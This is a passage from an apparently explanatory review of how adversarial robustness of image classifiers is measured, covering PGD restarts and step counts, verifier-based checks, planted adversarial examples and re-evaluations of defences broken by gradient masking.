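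These histograms look very different from the narrow ones of Mądry and colleagues, but the two results are compatible because the networks differ. The spread of final losses depends on how the classifier was trained, so testing ten images on ordinary and adversarially trained networks could not establish that a single run is enough in general. The later results also do not refute the conjecture about gradient-based attacks, since PGD itself broke logit squeezing.

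The slices of the loss surface are a less reliable guide to robustness than the attacks. On MNIST, a network with adversarial logit pairing but no other adversarial training kept 88.9% robust accuracy against 10,000 restarts, even though its loss had a local maximum at the original images, which might suggest hidden adversarial examples.

Restarts also produced the MNIST reversal described earlier. Full adversarial training scored higher with logit pairing than without it under the default attack (96.6% to 95.2%) and under a single run with better step settings. It scored lower with logit pairing only when the attack used restarts.

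Mosbach and colleagues compared eight training methods on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with ε = 16/255. The default attack used 10 steps of 2/255, and the stronger ones used 400 steps of 4/255. "Half" adversarial training mixes clean and adversarial images equally.

| Training method | 10 steps, 1 run | 400 steps, 1 run | 400 steps, 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit squeezing | 27.0% | 7.0% | 1.7% |
| Adversarial logit pairing alone | 23.6% | 11.7% | 10.7% |
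| Half adversarial training with logit pairing | 21.8% | 11.5% | 10.5% |
| Full adversarial training with logit pairing | 19.0% | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Half adversarial training | 18.6% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Full adversarial training | 16.0% | 7.6% | 6.7% |
| Clean logit pairing | 2.8% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Ordinary training | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Logit squeezing ranks first under the default attack and sixth under the strongest, ahead of only the two networks with no measured robustness left. A single run with more and larger steps was enough to drop it to sixth place, and restarts only widened the gap. Restarts did reverse the order of full adversarial training with and without logit pairing, but the final difference between those two is three images.

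The best-known attack on logit pairing worked mainly through longer runs. Kannan and colleagues had reported that their method raised accuracy on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, from 1.5% to 27.9% under a targeted attack, which tries to produce one particular wrong class for each image. Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018), in *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, found that accuracy fell significantly when they raised the number of steps in the released evaluation code from 20 to 100. Their own PGD attack, run for up to 1,000 steps, reduced accuracy to 0.6% and produced the target class for 98.6% of images. The loss surface was sometimes bumpier than an ordinary network's, and runs took longer to succeed.

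Kannan and colleagues accepted this result but replied that the 27.9% came from different models, which they had not released. The attack therefore shows that the published model had almost no robustness but doesn't directly test the 27.9% figure.

### Curves that level off

Networks with adversarial training usually lose much less accuracy when an evaluator adds restarts. In *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, Hendrycks, Lee and Mazeika (2019) adversarially trained a network on a low-resolution version of ImageNet and then on CIFAR-10. It scored 57.4% against 20 steps of PGD and 57.2% against 100. It scored 52.9% when Mosbach ran 100 steps with 1,000 restarts on 1,000 of the test images, although the small difference between 20 and 100 steps might suggest that the attack had already found nearly every image it could make the network misclassify.

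The smaller sample has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so chance could explain part of this 4.3-point difference, though probably not all of it. The paper's main claim held up. The new network still scored 7.1 points higher than an earlier adversarially trained network, which had scored 45.8%, even though the earlier one had faced a weaker attack.

In that case the curve stayed flat as the number of steps increased, but restarts found more errors. Shafahi, Ghiasi and colleagues (2019) found the opposite in *Label Smoothing and Logit Squeezing*. They combined logit squeezing with random noise on the training images and ran two checks on a CIFAR-10 network. They first repeated a 20-step attack on the cross-entropy loss, then switched to a form of margin loss and increased the number of steps.

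| Number of 20-step runs, cross-entropy | Robust accuracy | Number of steps, margin loss | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.3% | 20 | 49.73% |
| 2 | 50.84% | 40 | 45.33% |
| 4 | 50.24% | 100 | 42.36% |
| 7 | 50.04% | 400 | 41.58% |
| 9 | 49.86% | 1,000 | 40.94% |

Shafahi and colleagues say that accuracy plateaus at nine restarts. Accuracy was 49.86% after both eight and nine restarts, but the eighth had lowered it by 0.18 points, almost as much as the fourth (0.19 points). One restart without a drop is therefore weak evidence that more restarts would not lower accuracy further.

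The right-hand side of the table shows that changing the loss, while keeping 20 steps, lowered accuracy slightly more than nine runs on cross-entropy did. Doubling the steps then lowered it another 4.4 points, and 1,000 steps brought it to 40.94%, about nine points below the plateau. The plateau was therefore a limit of the 20-step cross-entropy attack, and the network's true robust accuracy was well below it.

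Shafahi and colleagues had also plotted slices of the loss around eight images. None of the surfaces looked convoluted, which they took as evidence that the network was not misleading the attack. But each slice varies the image along only two directions, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values.

*Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (Zoran, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2019) reports an even larger restart experiment. Its network takes several "glances" at an image and chooses which parts to weigh each time. The experiment compared this network on ImageNet with ResNet-152, a standard deep network, and with a network that smooths out noise in its internal features. All three were adversarially trained. The attacks targeted random wrong classes, with ε = 16/255.

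| Network | 1,000 steps, 1 run | 1,000 steps, 100 runs | 250 steps with Adam |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 37.41% | 35.75% | 26.38% |
| Feature denoising | 43.57% | 41.37% | 32.99% |
| Sequential attention | 46.74% | 45.78% | 36.83% |

Increasing the number of runs from 1 to 100 lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.2 points, and Zoran and colleagues concluded that all three networks were quite robust to restarts. They then replaced the signed steps with Adam, an optimiser that uses earlier gradients to adapt the step for each coordinate. The Adam attack lowered accuracy 8 to 9 points further than the 100 runs had, with 250 steps instead of 100,000 in total.

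The attacks were targeted at a particular class, and Adam's success rate at producing that class was only about 2 points higher than that of one long run of PGD. Most of the additional errors were in a class that was neither the correct one nor the target. The result therefore conflicts less than it first seems to with the conjecture that no gradient-based attack does much better than PGD. The order of the three networks stayed the same throughout.

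Targeting the attack at a specific wrong answer made a bigger difference than the number of restarts. With a hundred restarts of the targeted attack, the sequential attention model's score was stable at about 46%, but this is an easier test for the model than robust accuracy as defined here. When Zoran and colleagues let the attack produce any wrong answer, with the same ε and only 200 steps, the model scored 9.8%.

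Each restart runs the same search from a new random starting point, with the same loss, step size and number of steps, so all of the runs share the same weaknesses. If the measured robust accuracy levels off as restarts are added, that shows only that a few more runs of the same attack would not lower it much further.

Recent papers still draw stronger conclusions. *MemLoss* (2025), on reusing adversarial examples during training, reports a robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 of 52.23% with 40 steps of PGD, 52.13% with 200 and 52.10% with 500. More restarts also made only a nominal difference. The paper concludes that the attack is reaching its potential and that the network does not obscure its gradients. Flat curves for both steps and restarts are better evidence than one alone, since the networks of Hendrycks and Shafahi each had a flat curve in one setting and further errors in another. But both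 curves come from the same basic attack. The paper also includes a 40-step attack with a different loss, which is a more informative check because it could succeed where every run of the basic attack fails.

The recent paper *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* uses restarts to check a comparison, and its main conclusion held up with three random starts per input. This is a mild test, because if each run has a one in ten chance of finding an adversarial example, three runs have only a 27% chance of finding one.

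*Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) uses five starts of the attack to check a ranking of systems that steer several agents across a grid while an attacker alters what the agents observe. It runs 30 episodes from each start and reports the lowest of the five success rates. As with images, it would be stricter to count an episode as a failure if the attack succeeds from any of the five starts.

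### Dividing a budget between steps and restarts

Suppose an evaluator can spend N gradients on an image, each run takes n steps, and a run of that length succeeds with probability p(n). The chance that every run misses is then

(1 − p(n))^(N/n).

Suppose an attack has a budget of 600 gradients, and a fifth of the random starts on an image lead to an error, but only after 50 steps. Twelve runs of 50 steps miss the error 7% of the time, six runs of 100 steps miss it 26% of the time, and a single run of 600 steps misses it 80% of the time. Twenty-four runs of 25 steps always miss it. It therefore makes sense to lengthen the runs until further steps stop helping, and then use the rest of the budget for restarts. Different images need different numbers of steps, so no single split between steps and restarts is best for every image in a test set.

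The MNIST results of Mądry and colleagues show that the number of steps and the number of restarts both matter. Increasing a single run from 40 steps to 100 takes 60 more gradients per image and lowers measured robust accuracy by 1.4 points. Using 20 runs of 40 steps instead of one takes 760 more gradients per image and lowers it by 2.8 points. Making both changes lowers it by 3.9 points, almost the sum of the two separate effects, so neither change could replace the other.

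An attack with a handful of restarts may still overestimate robustness if its runs are too short. In *Margin-Drop Coordinates for Cross-Budget Robustness Evaluation*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested 42 pretrained image encoders, networks that turn an image into a list of features for a simple classifier to use. They ran PGD with five restarts for each of two step sizes, first with 10 steps and then with 200. They measured the share of initially correct images that still scored higher for the correct class than for the class that was its closest rival before the attack. Increasing the steps from 10 to 200 lowered this share from 60.1% to 8.4% for one encoder, ViT-B/16, but by only 2.0 percentage points for another, DINO ViT-S/16.

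Of the 42 encoders, 17 lost at least 20 points. The short attack's score gave almost no indication of which ones would, with a rank correlation of −0.006. The long attack took 41 GPU-hours and the short one took 2, so Huang and colleagues looked for a warning sign that needed less compute. They measured how much further the 10-step attack got than a single full-size step, relative to the progress that the initial gradient predicts. Encoders on which the extra steps gained a lot tended to lose the most points under the long attack, with a rank correlation of 0.81. If an evaluator could run the long attack on only 11 encoders, choosing them by this measure would find 11 of the 17 fragile ones, compared with 5 if they were chosen by the short attack's score.

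Attacks with 200 steps still missed some adversarial examples. In a smaller test on five encoders, Huang and colleagues took images that had survived 200 steps and attacked them with 500. The longer attack broke another 27.9% in the most fragile group.

Changing the number of steps can also reverse a ranking, even when the number of restarts stays the same. Zoran and colleagues compared eight networks, including two versions of their sequential attention model, one trained with 10-step attacks and the other with 30-step attacks. Against 10-step attacks, the 10-step version ranked first with 57.45% accuracy, and the 30-step version tied for fifth with 55.08%. Against 1,000-step attacks, the 10-step version fell to third with 38.70%, and the 30-step version ranked first with 46.11%.

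More steps help only if they are large enough. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a study of classifiers for cybersecurity data, 10-step PGD initially looked weaker than an attack that takes one full-size step, because PGD's step size was 0.01. Ten such steps can change a feature by at most 0.1, while the one-step attack changes it by the full ε = 0.3. PGD became stronger as the step size increased, and overtook the one-step attack at 0.05 and above.

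A PGD run can continue long after it has any chance of success. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found that when l-infinity PGD with a fixed step size cannot make the model misclassify an image, it often falls into a cycle, for example stepping back and forth between two points on the boundary. Ordinary PGD is deterministic after its start, so once it returns to an earlier point, it repeats the same path indefinitely.

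Their method stores a short fingerprint of every point and stops the run when a point recurs. This gives exactly the same robust accuracy as the full run, with up to 96% fewer steps. The savings matter because some images need thousands of steps, even though the median successful run on an undefended ImageNet network took three. An evaluator who stops at a cycle can use the remaining steps for a new start. The same rule would not be safe for an attack that changes its step size or uses momentum, because such an attack can move differently when it returns to a point.

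### Starting points that differ more

Uniformly random starts can differ widely in pixel values and still get almost the same scores from the classifier. *Diversity can be Transferred* (2020) addresses this with output-diversified initialisation. Before each run, the method draws a new random weight for every class and takes a few gradient steps to increase the weighted sum of the class scores, which moves the scores in a random direction. The ordinary attack then starts from the resulting image.

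On an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network, the average distance between the network's scores at two starting points was 6.41 with this method and 0.38 with uniform starts. Taking the same number of ordinary PGD steps raised the distance only to 0.43, so the increase came from the random direction, not the extra steps. Each preparatory step takes about as long as a PGD step, so an attack with a fixed amount of computation has fewer steps left for PGD itself.

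More varied scores can help if different wrong classes lie in different parts of the allowed region, but they do not guarantee more successes. Adding restarts increases R in the formula (1 − p)ᴿ, and choosing starts better can also increase p. If it raised p from 0.1 to 0.2 for some image, the chance that twelve runs all miss would fall from 28% to 7%. The multi-targeted attack described earlier, which aims each run at a different wrong class, has a similar purpose but needs a run for every class it tries.

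A search can also become more varied without restarts. *Enhancing Output Diversity Improves Conjugate Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks* (2024) describes an attack that does this by combining each new gradient with the previous search direction. *Diversified Adversarial Attacks based on Conjugate Gradient Method* (2022) tested that attack and found almost the same success rate with five runs of 100 steps as with one run of 500. Extra steps are less likely to replace restarts in PGD, because it tends to keep heading for the same local maximum.

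## Tests in which the right answer is known

A curve of robust accuracy that levels off does not show how many adversarial examples the attack missed. To count the misses directly, researchers need images known to have an adversarial example. They can identify such images with a verifier, or alter a classifier so that it must have an adversarial example at a point they chose.

### Turning a network into a set of constraints

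Many image classifiers alternate between linear layers, which compute weighted sums, and rectified linear units (ReLUs), which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* describes a verifier that writes such a network as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. The linear layers and the limits on each pixel are already linear constraints, so only the ReLUs need to be reformulated.

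Take a ReLU with input v and output y = max(v, 0), and suppose v always lies between l and u in the allowed region. If u ≤ 0, the output is always 0, and if l ≥ 0, it always equals the input. Both cases are linear. Otherwise the verifier adds a variable a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ v, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ v − l(1 − a).

Setting a = 0 forces y to equal 0, and setting a = 1 forces y to equal v. A final constraint requires some wrong class to outscore the correct one. If the solver finds values that satisfy all the constraints, they include an adversarial example. If it proves that no such values exist, the image is safe.

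The earlier two-dimensional example needs only one ReLU. If s = x₁ + x₂, class B's score is −0.5s − 1.5 + y, where y = max(2.5s − 1.5, 0). With a = 0, B's highest score is −0.5, at the corner (−1, −1) where the first PGD run got stuck. With a = 1, B's highest score is 1, at the corner (1, 1), so an adversarial example exists. The verifier considers both cases, so its result doesn't depend on a starting point. It can also minimise the size of the change, which gives the exact distance to the nearest adversarial example, 0.75.

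A network with k undecided ReLUs has up to 2ᵏ cases, but the solver skips most of them. It lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem much easier. If even this looser version has no solution for a group of cases, the solver discards the whole group. Tight bounds l and u also settle many ReLUs in advance. One small convolutional network for MNIST has 4,804 ReLUs, but on average only 121 remained undecided at an l-infinity budget of 0.1. For over 95% of the images, the solver never had to split the problem into cases.

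### How many adversarial examples PGD missed

The verifier determined the exact robust accuracy of five MNIST networks on the full test set and gave upper and lower limits for six other networks. The table gives the results as error rates, so robust accuracy is 100% minus the figure shown. "Certified" training minimises a provable upper limit on the worst loss in the allowed region. The last column shows the miss rate m, calculated from the other figures with the earlier formula.

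| Network and training | ε | Error without attack | Error found by PGD | True error | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MNIST** | | | | | |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.19% | 2.62% | 2.73–2.74% | 7–8% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| Small convolutional, adversarial | 0.1 | 0.96% | 4.10% | 4.21–7.21% | 3–50% |
| Two layers of 200 units, adversarial | 0.1 | 4.02% | 9.03% | 9.74% | 12% |
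| One layer of 500 units, certified | 0.1 | 4.18% | 11.51% | 14.36–30.81% | 28–72% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| Large convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.16% | 19.70% | 24.12–24.19% | 34% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| Small convolutional, certified | 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |
| **CIFAR-10** | | | | | |
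| Small convolutional, certified | 2/255 | 39.14% | 48.23% | 49.84–50.20% | 15–18% |
| Residual, certified | 8/255 | 72.93% | 76.52% | 77.29–77.60% | 18–23% |

PGD missed some adversarial examples on every network. The four small convolutional networks with certified training on MNIST have the same design, but each was trained for a different perturbation budget ε. Among these networks, PGD's miss rate rises from 11% at ε = 0.1 to 43% at ε = 0.4. At ε = 0.4, PGD gives a robust accuracy of 60.8%, but the true value is 51.0%.

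The misses also distort comparisons between networks. At ε = 0.3, PGD correctly ranks the large certified network above the small one, but it measures a lead of 3.0 points when the true lead is 1.6 or 1.7. It overstates the lead because it missed more of the large network's vulnerable images.

The paper's comparison of PGD's success with adversarial distance, mentioned earlier, used one random start per image, so it does not show how many of the missed examples more starts would have found. Among images whose nearest adversarial example was equally far away, PGD succeeded less often on networks trained for larger budgets, so distance is not the only thing that affects its success. The paper also points out that someone could make a network look robust to PGD by training it to have as many adversarial examples as possible just inside the budget, where PGD is most likely to miss them.

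### Provably smallest perturbations

A verifier can also measure how far an attack overestimates the smallest adversarial distance. In *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017) started from an adversarial example found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient-based method that jointly minimises the distance and a penalty for missing the target class. They then used the verifier Reluplex to check whether a closer one existed, halving the remaining range of distances with each check until they knew the smallest distance to within 0.001.

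The test covered ten MNIST images and all nine wrong classes of each, on two small networks with the same design, one with ordinary training and the other with adversarial training. For l-infinity distance, Reluplex finished 38 of the 90 searches on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one. In the finished searches, the smallest distance was on average about 12% below the attack's result.

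The 35 searches that finished on both networks allow a fair comparison. The attack's average distance was 0.042 on the ordinary network and 0.180 on the adversarially trained one, and the true averages were 0.039 and 0.165. The attack overestimated both by similar proportions, so it ranked the networks correctly and was nearly right that adversarial training had made the distance about four times larger. (In 7 of the 35 cases, adversarial training had actually brought the nearest example closer.)

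Individual errors could be much larger. Carlini and colleagues often found adversarial examples 30% or 40% closer than the attack's. Gradient descent found the closest example when they moved the starting point slightly towards it, but taking random steps before the descent did not help significantly. This suggests that random starts rarely landed in the right basin, although the paper doesn't report their success rate. The errors were also correlated. If the attack did badly for one wrong class, it often did badly for others on the same image, so nine targeted searches protect less against error than nine independent ones would.

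### PGD against current verifiers

Verifiers have improved much since then, and an annual competition now compares them on common tasks. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 13 tools. One of them, SuperSimple, is deliberately basic: it runs PGD and then tries some quick proofs. The table below counts violations, which are inputs that break the property the tools had to check, such as adversarial examples. SuperSimple's count therefore shows how many violations a plain PGD search can find.

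| Task | Properties | Violations found by the best tool | Violations found by SuperSimple | Properties the best tool left unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 186 | 47 | 38 | 0 |
| Sentence classification | 1,080 | 662 | 662 | 0 |
| Malware classification | 150 | 29 | 29 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 images | 200 | 33 | 33 | 40 |
| Tiny ImageNet images | 200 | 39 | 35 | 22 |
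| Difficult cases from certified networks | 60 | 11 | 11 | 22 |

The first three tasks are the most informative, because the best tools resolved every property. PGD found every violation in sentence and malware classification but missed 9 of the 47 in collision avoidance, or 19%. The collision-avoidance networks have only five inputs and 300 ReLUs, so PGD can miss violations even in small networks.

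The tie on CIFAR-100 is weaker evidence. The task's designers kept a small share of images with adversarial examples, presumably ones that an attack had already found. Verifiers often run their own attack before attempting a proof, so many of the best tool's violations may also come from gradient search. If all 40 unresolved images had adversarial examples, PGD's miss rate would be 55% rather than zero.

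### When neither the attack nor the verifier succeeds

An image is unresolved if the attack found no adversarial example and the verifier ran out of time before finding one or proving that none exists. Such an image could be safe or vulnerable, so true robust accuracy lies between the share of images that the verifier proved safe and the share on which neither the attack nor the verifier found an adversarial example.

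The one-layer network in the table from *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* had 1,645 unresolved images out of 10,000. An earlier, less exact verifier had proved 372 of these safe, so a timeout does not indicate that an image is vulnerable. The paper also reports results for a version of the network with most weights set to zero, which was easier to verify and had nearly the same ordinary error. Its true adversarial error was between 15.0% and 18.3%, while the original's was between 14.4% and 30.8%. This suggests that many of the original's unresolved images were safe, but does not prove it, because the two networks are different.

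Unresolved images can also leave it unclear which network is more robust. Ladner and colleagues list results for two CIFAR-10 networks with certified training at ε = 2/255, one a wider version of the other. A leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images.

| Network | Proved safe | Unresolved | Robust accuracy if all unresolved images are safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard width | 66.0% | 6.6% | 72.6% |
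| Wide | 60.3% | 14.3% | 74.6% |

The standard network is proven robust on more images, but the wide network would be ahead if every unresolved image counted as robust, so either could be the more robust. An evaluation based only on attacks counts an unresolved image as robust unless its attack breaks it.

Verifiers leave fewer cases unresolved when networks are small or their training makes proofs easier. Two small convolutional networks in the MNIST table have the same design, but verification took an average of 3.5 seconds per image after certified training and 136 seconds after adversarial training. The adversarially trained network averaged 546 undecided ReLUs, compared with 121 for the other. Even across six networks with certified training in the 2026 report, α,β-CROWN left 2,994 of 60,000 properties unresolved.

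The networks with exact answers are therefore not a representative sample. A network with few undecided ReLUs is closer to linear within the allowed region, which should also make it easier for PGD to increase the loss. Miss rates may be higher on other networks, although PGD still missed 43% of the vulnerable images on one network with exact answers.

### Planting an adversarial example

Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues (2022), in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*, avoid the need for a proof by creating the adversarial example themselves. Their test works on classifiers of any size, as long as it is possible to replace the last layer. In most networks, this layer turns a list of features, computed by all the earlier layers, into class scores. For each test image, the procedure is as follows:

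1. Draw random points well inside the allowed region around the image, usually 999 of them, and one point at a corner of the region.
2. Run all these points and the original image through the earlier layers, which stay unchanged, and record their features.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, so that it puts the corner point in one class and everything else in the other. If it cannot separate them perfectly, skip the image.
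4. Rescale the new layer so that its scores have a similar range to the original classifier's, and move its decision boundary very close to the corner point.
5. Run the original attack on the altered classifier, with the original image as its starting image.

The corner point is within the budget and has a different class from the original image, so it is an adversarial example. If the attack finds no adversarial example, it has missed one that is known to exist. The test score is the share of images on which the attack succeeds. Zimmermann and colleagues used 512 CIFAR-10 images and set the pass mark at 0.95.

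They also attack the altered classifier by random sampling, to check that the test is hard enough. If a few hundred random points usually include an adversarial example, a success by the real attack is little evidence that the attack is strong. Adding inner points or moving the boundary closer to the planted point makes the test harder.

Suppose again that an attack may change two coordinates by up to 1 each, starting from (0, 0), and that the earlier layers compute a single feature, x₁ + x₂. The original input and three random inner points have features of 0, 0.1, 0.5 and 1.1, and the planted corner (1, 1) has a feature of 2. The new last layer can use any threshold between 1.1 and 2. With a threshold of 1.85, adversarial examples fill 0.28% of the square, and 20 random samples have about a 5% chance of including one. PGD follows the slope of the feature to (1, 1) from any starting point,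 so it passes the test.

If the classifier rounds the feature to the nearest 0.1, the same points are adversarial, but the gradient is zero almost everywhere, so PGD never leaves its starting point. Twelve restarts are equivalent to twelve random guesses, with a combined success rate of about 3%. Failing this test would show that the attack is too weak, whereas the same failure on the original classifier might have been mistaken for robustness. With a threshold of 1.55, the adversarial area is nine times larger and at least one of 20 random samples succeeds 40% of the time, so a success would be weaker evidence that the attack is strong.

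### What the planted test caught

Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to the original evaluations of 13 published defences, and 11 evaluations failed. Other researchers had already broken nine of those 11 defences with stronger attacks, and Zimmermann and colleagues broke the other two. For one of these two, the original attack found a planted example for only 4% of the images. A corrected attack found one every time and lowered the defence's measured robust accuracy from 60.15% to 1% or less.

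The scores can also separate stronger attacks from weaker ones. On one defence, three attacks gave robust accuracies of 32.3%, 8.2% and 0.7%. As Zimmermann and colleagues made the planted examples harder to find, the first two attacks succeeded less often, while the third still succeeded every time.

All 13 original evaluations had overestimated robustness, so the test missed two of them. In one case, the attack tried to change the classifier's predicted label even when that label was already wrong, so it sometimes made the label correct. The altered classifier is right on every original image by construction, so the test could not reveal this mistake. In the other case, the test was too easy, as random sampling succeeded more than 75% of the time even with 9,999 inner points.

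None of the original evaluations was sound, so they cannot show how often the test would reject a sound one. The improved attacks provide a partial check, since nine of the 13 passed and the four that failed had still sharply lowered the measured robustness of their defences. A failed test is therefore evidence that an attack misses adversarial examples, but not that the robustness it measures is far from the true value.

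A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. The altered classifier has two classes instead of ten and a new decision boundary, and its planted point is a random corner. An attack may find that point and still miss the original classifier's own adversarial examples, which can lie elsewhere and have much smaller basins. For the same reason, an evaluator cannot use 1 minus the test score as the miss rate m. Zimmermann and colleagues also recommend starting with the hardest settings and making the test easier until the attack nearly always succeeds. This avoids rejecting good attacks for failing an unreasonably hard test, but almost any attack would pass a test that was easy enough, so the comparison with random sampling is essential.

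Defences that reject suspicious inputs need two versions of the test. The detector must miss the planted point in one version and flag it in the other, and the attack has to find the point in both. With only the first version, an attack that ignores the detector could pass whenever the detector rarely flags inputs in the altered task.

### Examples that a thousand restarts did not find

Researchers can also plant adversarial examples that are meant to stay hidden. Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) did this in *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers. They trained 26 small networks to misclassify ten chosen points each while resisting PGD everywhere else in the allowed regions. They then attacked the networks with AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's ensemble of attacks, and with PGD using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps. The attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted examples.

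By the earlier formula, a thousand failures in a row would be unlikely if a single run had more than a 0.3% chance of success. Yet an adversarial example existed in every case, in networks with only 10 to 75 inputs. In two networks that Zhou and colleagues examined more closely, the planted points were on average less than 0.001 in l-infinity distance from the nearest correctly classified point. The budgets were 0.5 and 0.2, so a gradient search could easily miss regions this small.

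These results do not show how often restarts fail on ordinary networks, because these networks were deliberately trained to hide the examples and the benchmark kept only examples that the attacks failed to find. A verifier can do better on such networks. Ladner and colleagues report that in the 2026 competition, which included 60 properties from a newer version of this benchmark, α,β-CROWN found 45 violations and SuperSimple found none.

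Zhou and colleagues built the benchmark because verifiers can make mistakes. In the 2023 competition, one tool reported that it had proved every property in a set of image-classification tasks. The proofs later turned out to be invalid, but no other tool had found a violation that would have exposed the error. Zhou and colleagues found that α,β-CROWN and another verifier, NeuralSAT, also declared some networks safe on inputs with planted adversarial examples. Both relied on the same software library, which mishandled a type of layer that averages neighbouring values. The library's developers fixed the error after receiving the test cases.

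## Published defences attacked again

Most published defences are too large for a verifier to check, so errors in their evaluations are usually found when other researchers attack the defences again. If the new attack uses the same classifier, test images and perturbation budget, the drop in robust accuracy is a lower bound on the original overestimate. Re-evaluations also often show why the first attack failed, and so whether restarting it could have helped.

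### Missing, random and vanishing gradients

Gradient masking occurs when a model's gradients are useless to an attack even though adversarial examples exist. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed without a proof to resist an attacker who knows the whole model. Seven relied on gradient masking. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partially.

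One of the seven, thermometer encoding, replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros that record which thresholds the value exceeds. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the pixel value usually leaves this code unchanged, so the gradient with respect to the pixel value is zero almost everywhere. The defence's designers built an attack that searches over the codes, and used it both to train a CIFAR-10 network and to test it. They reported a robust accuracy of 80% at ε = 0.031, or about 8/255.

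Athalye and colleagues lowered this to 30% with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence to compute the loss, but replaces the encoding with a smooth function to compute the gradient, which makes the gradient slightly wrong but still useful. Ordinary adversarial training gives about 50% at this budget, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust, probably because the network had trained against a weak attack. Restarts of ordinary PGD would only have been random guesses, as in the earlier example with a rounded feature.

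The original results already contained a warning sign. Adversarial examples made for a different network lowered the accuracy to 67%, although an attack that cannot use the defended network's gradients should do worse than one that can. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- An attack with one step beats an attack with many.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient search finds none.
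- A larger budget does not make the attack more successful.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, examined a defence that combines several networks through an error-correcting code. It kept nearly 40% accuracy at ε = 0.5, a budget large enough to turn every image grey, which was a sign that the attack was failing. A series of logarithms and exponentials had made the gradients numerically unstable. Removing them and changing the loss cut robust accuracy at ε = 0.031 from the reported 57% to below 20%. Restarts helped only after the gradients worked, when Tramèr and colleagues attacked each wrong class separately, with five random starts per class, and counted a success at any step. This brought accuracy below 5%.

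Other defences have gradients that change at random. One of the ICLR defences resizes each image by a random amount and pads it at random before classifying it. Its designers attacked a fixed set of resizing and padding patterns and reported 32.8% accuracy on ImageNet images that the network had originally classified correctly. Athalye and colleagues instead drew new patterns at every step and averaged their gradients:

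gradient ≈ (1/k) × the sum of ∇L(tᵢ(x)) over k random transformations tᵢ.

Expectation over transformation reduced the accuracy to 0%. An attack counted as successful only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten, so chance errors do not explain the result. Restarting the original attack would have produced more images fitted to the same fixed patterns.

A later evaluation used restarts against ME-Net, a defence that masks out many pixels at random and reconstructs the image, but they were not enough. Tramèr and colleagues reproduced the original attack on two versions of ME-Net and measured accuracies of 35% and 50%. When they averaged the gradient over 40 random masks at each step, the accuracies fell to 15% and 32%.

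Gradients can also vanish in a long computation. PixelDefend cleans an image with a generative model before classifying it. Its designers thought it impractical to attack the whole procedure, and reported 46% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Athalye and colleagues measured 9% using BPDA, which here meant treating the cleaning step as if it returned the image unchanged when computing gradients.

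Gradient masking can occur without any defence. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes ballot-reading networks that became so confident after training that their gradients rounded to zero. A modified loss function restored usable gradients.

### Defences fitted to the test attack

A defence may have perfectly good gradients and still look too robust if its designers fit it to the attack they use for testing. Uesato and colleagues, in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, call the gap between a model's true worst-case loss and the loss an attack finds the model's obscurity to that attack:

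obscurity = true adversarial risk − risk measured by the attack.

If the loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, obscurity equals the overestimate of robust accuracy. The overestimate depends on both the model and the attack, so the same model can have high obscurity to one attack and almost none to another.

One example is the high-level guided denoiser, a network trained to clean adversarial images so that a classifier gives them nearly the same scores as the originals. Its designers tested it on adversarial images made for the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues replicated that test and measured 75% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 2/255. When they then ran PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, accuracy fell to 0%. More restarts of the original attack would only have produced more images made for the classifier alone.

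For defences without useful gradients they used SPSA, the gradient-free attack that Mosbach and colleagues later tried on logit pairing. Each step draws random vectors v whose entries are all +1 or −1, and estimates the gradient as the average of

v × [L(x + δv) − L(x − δv)] / 2δ.

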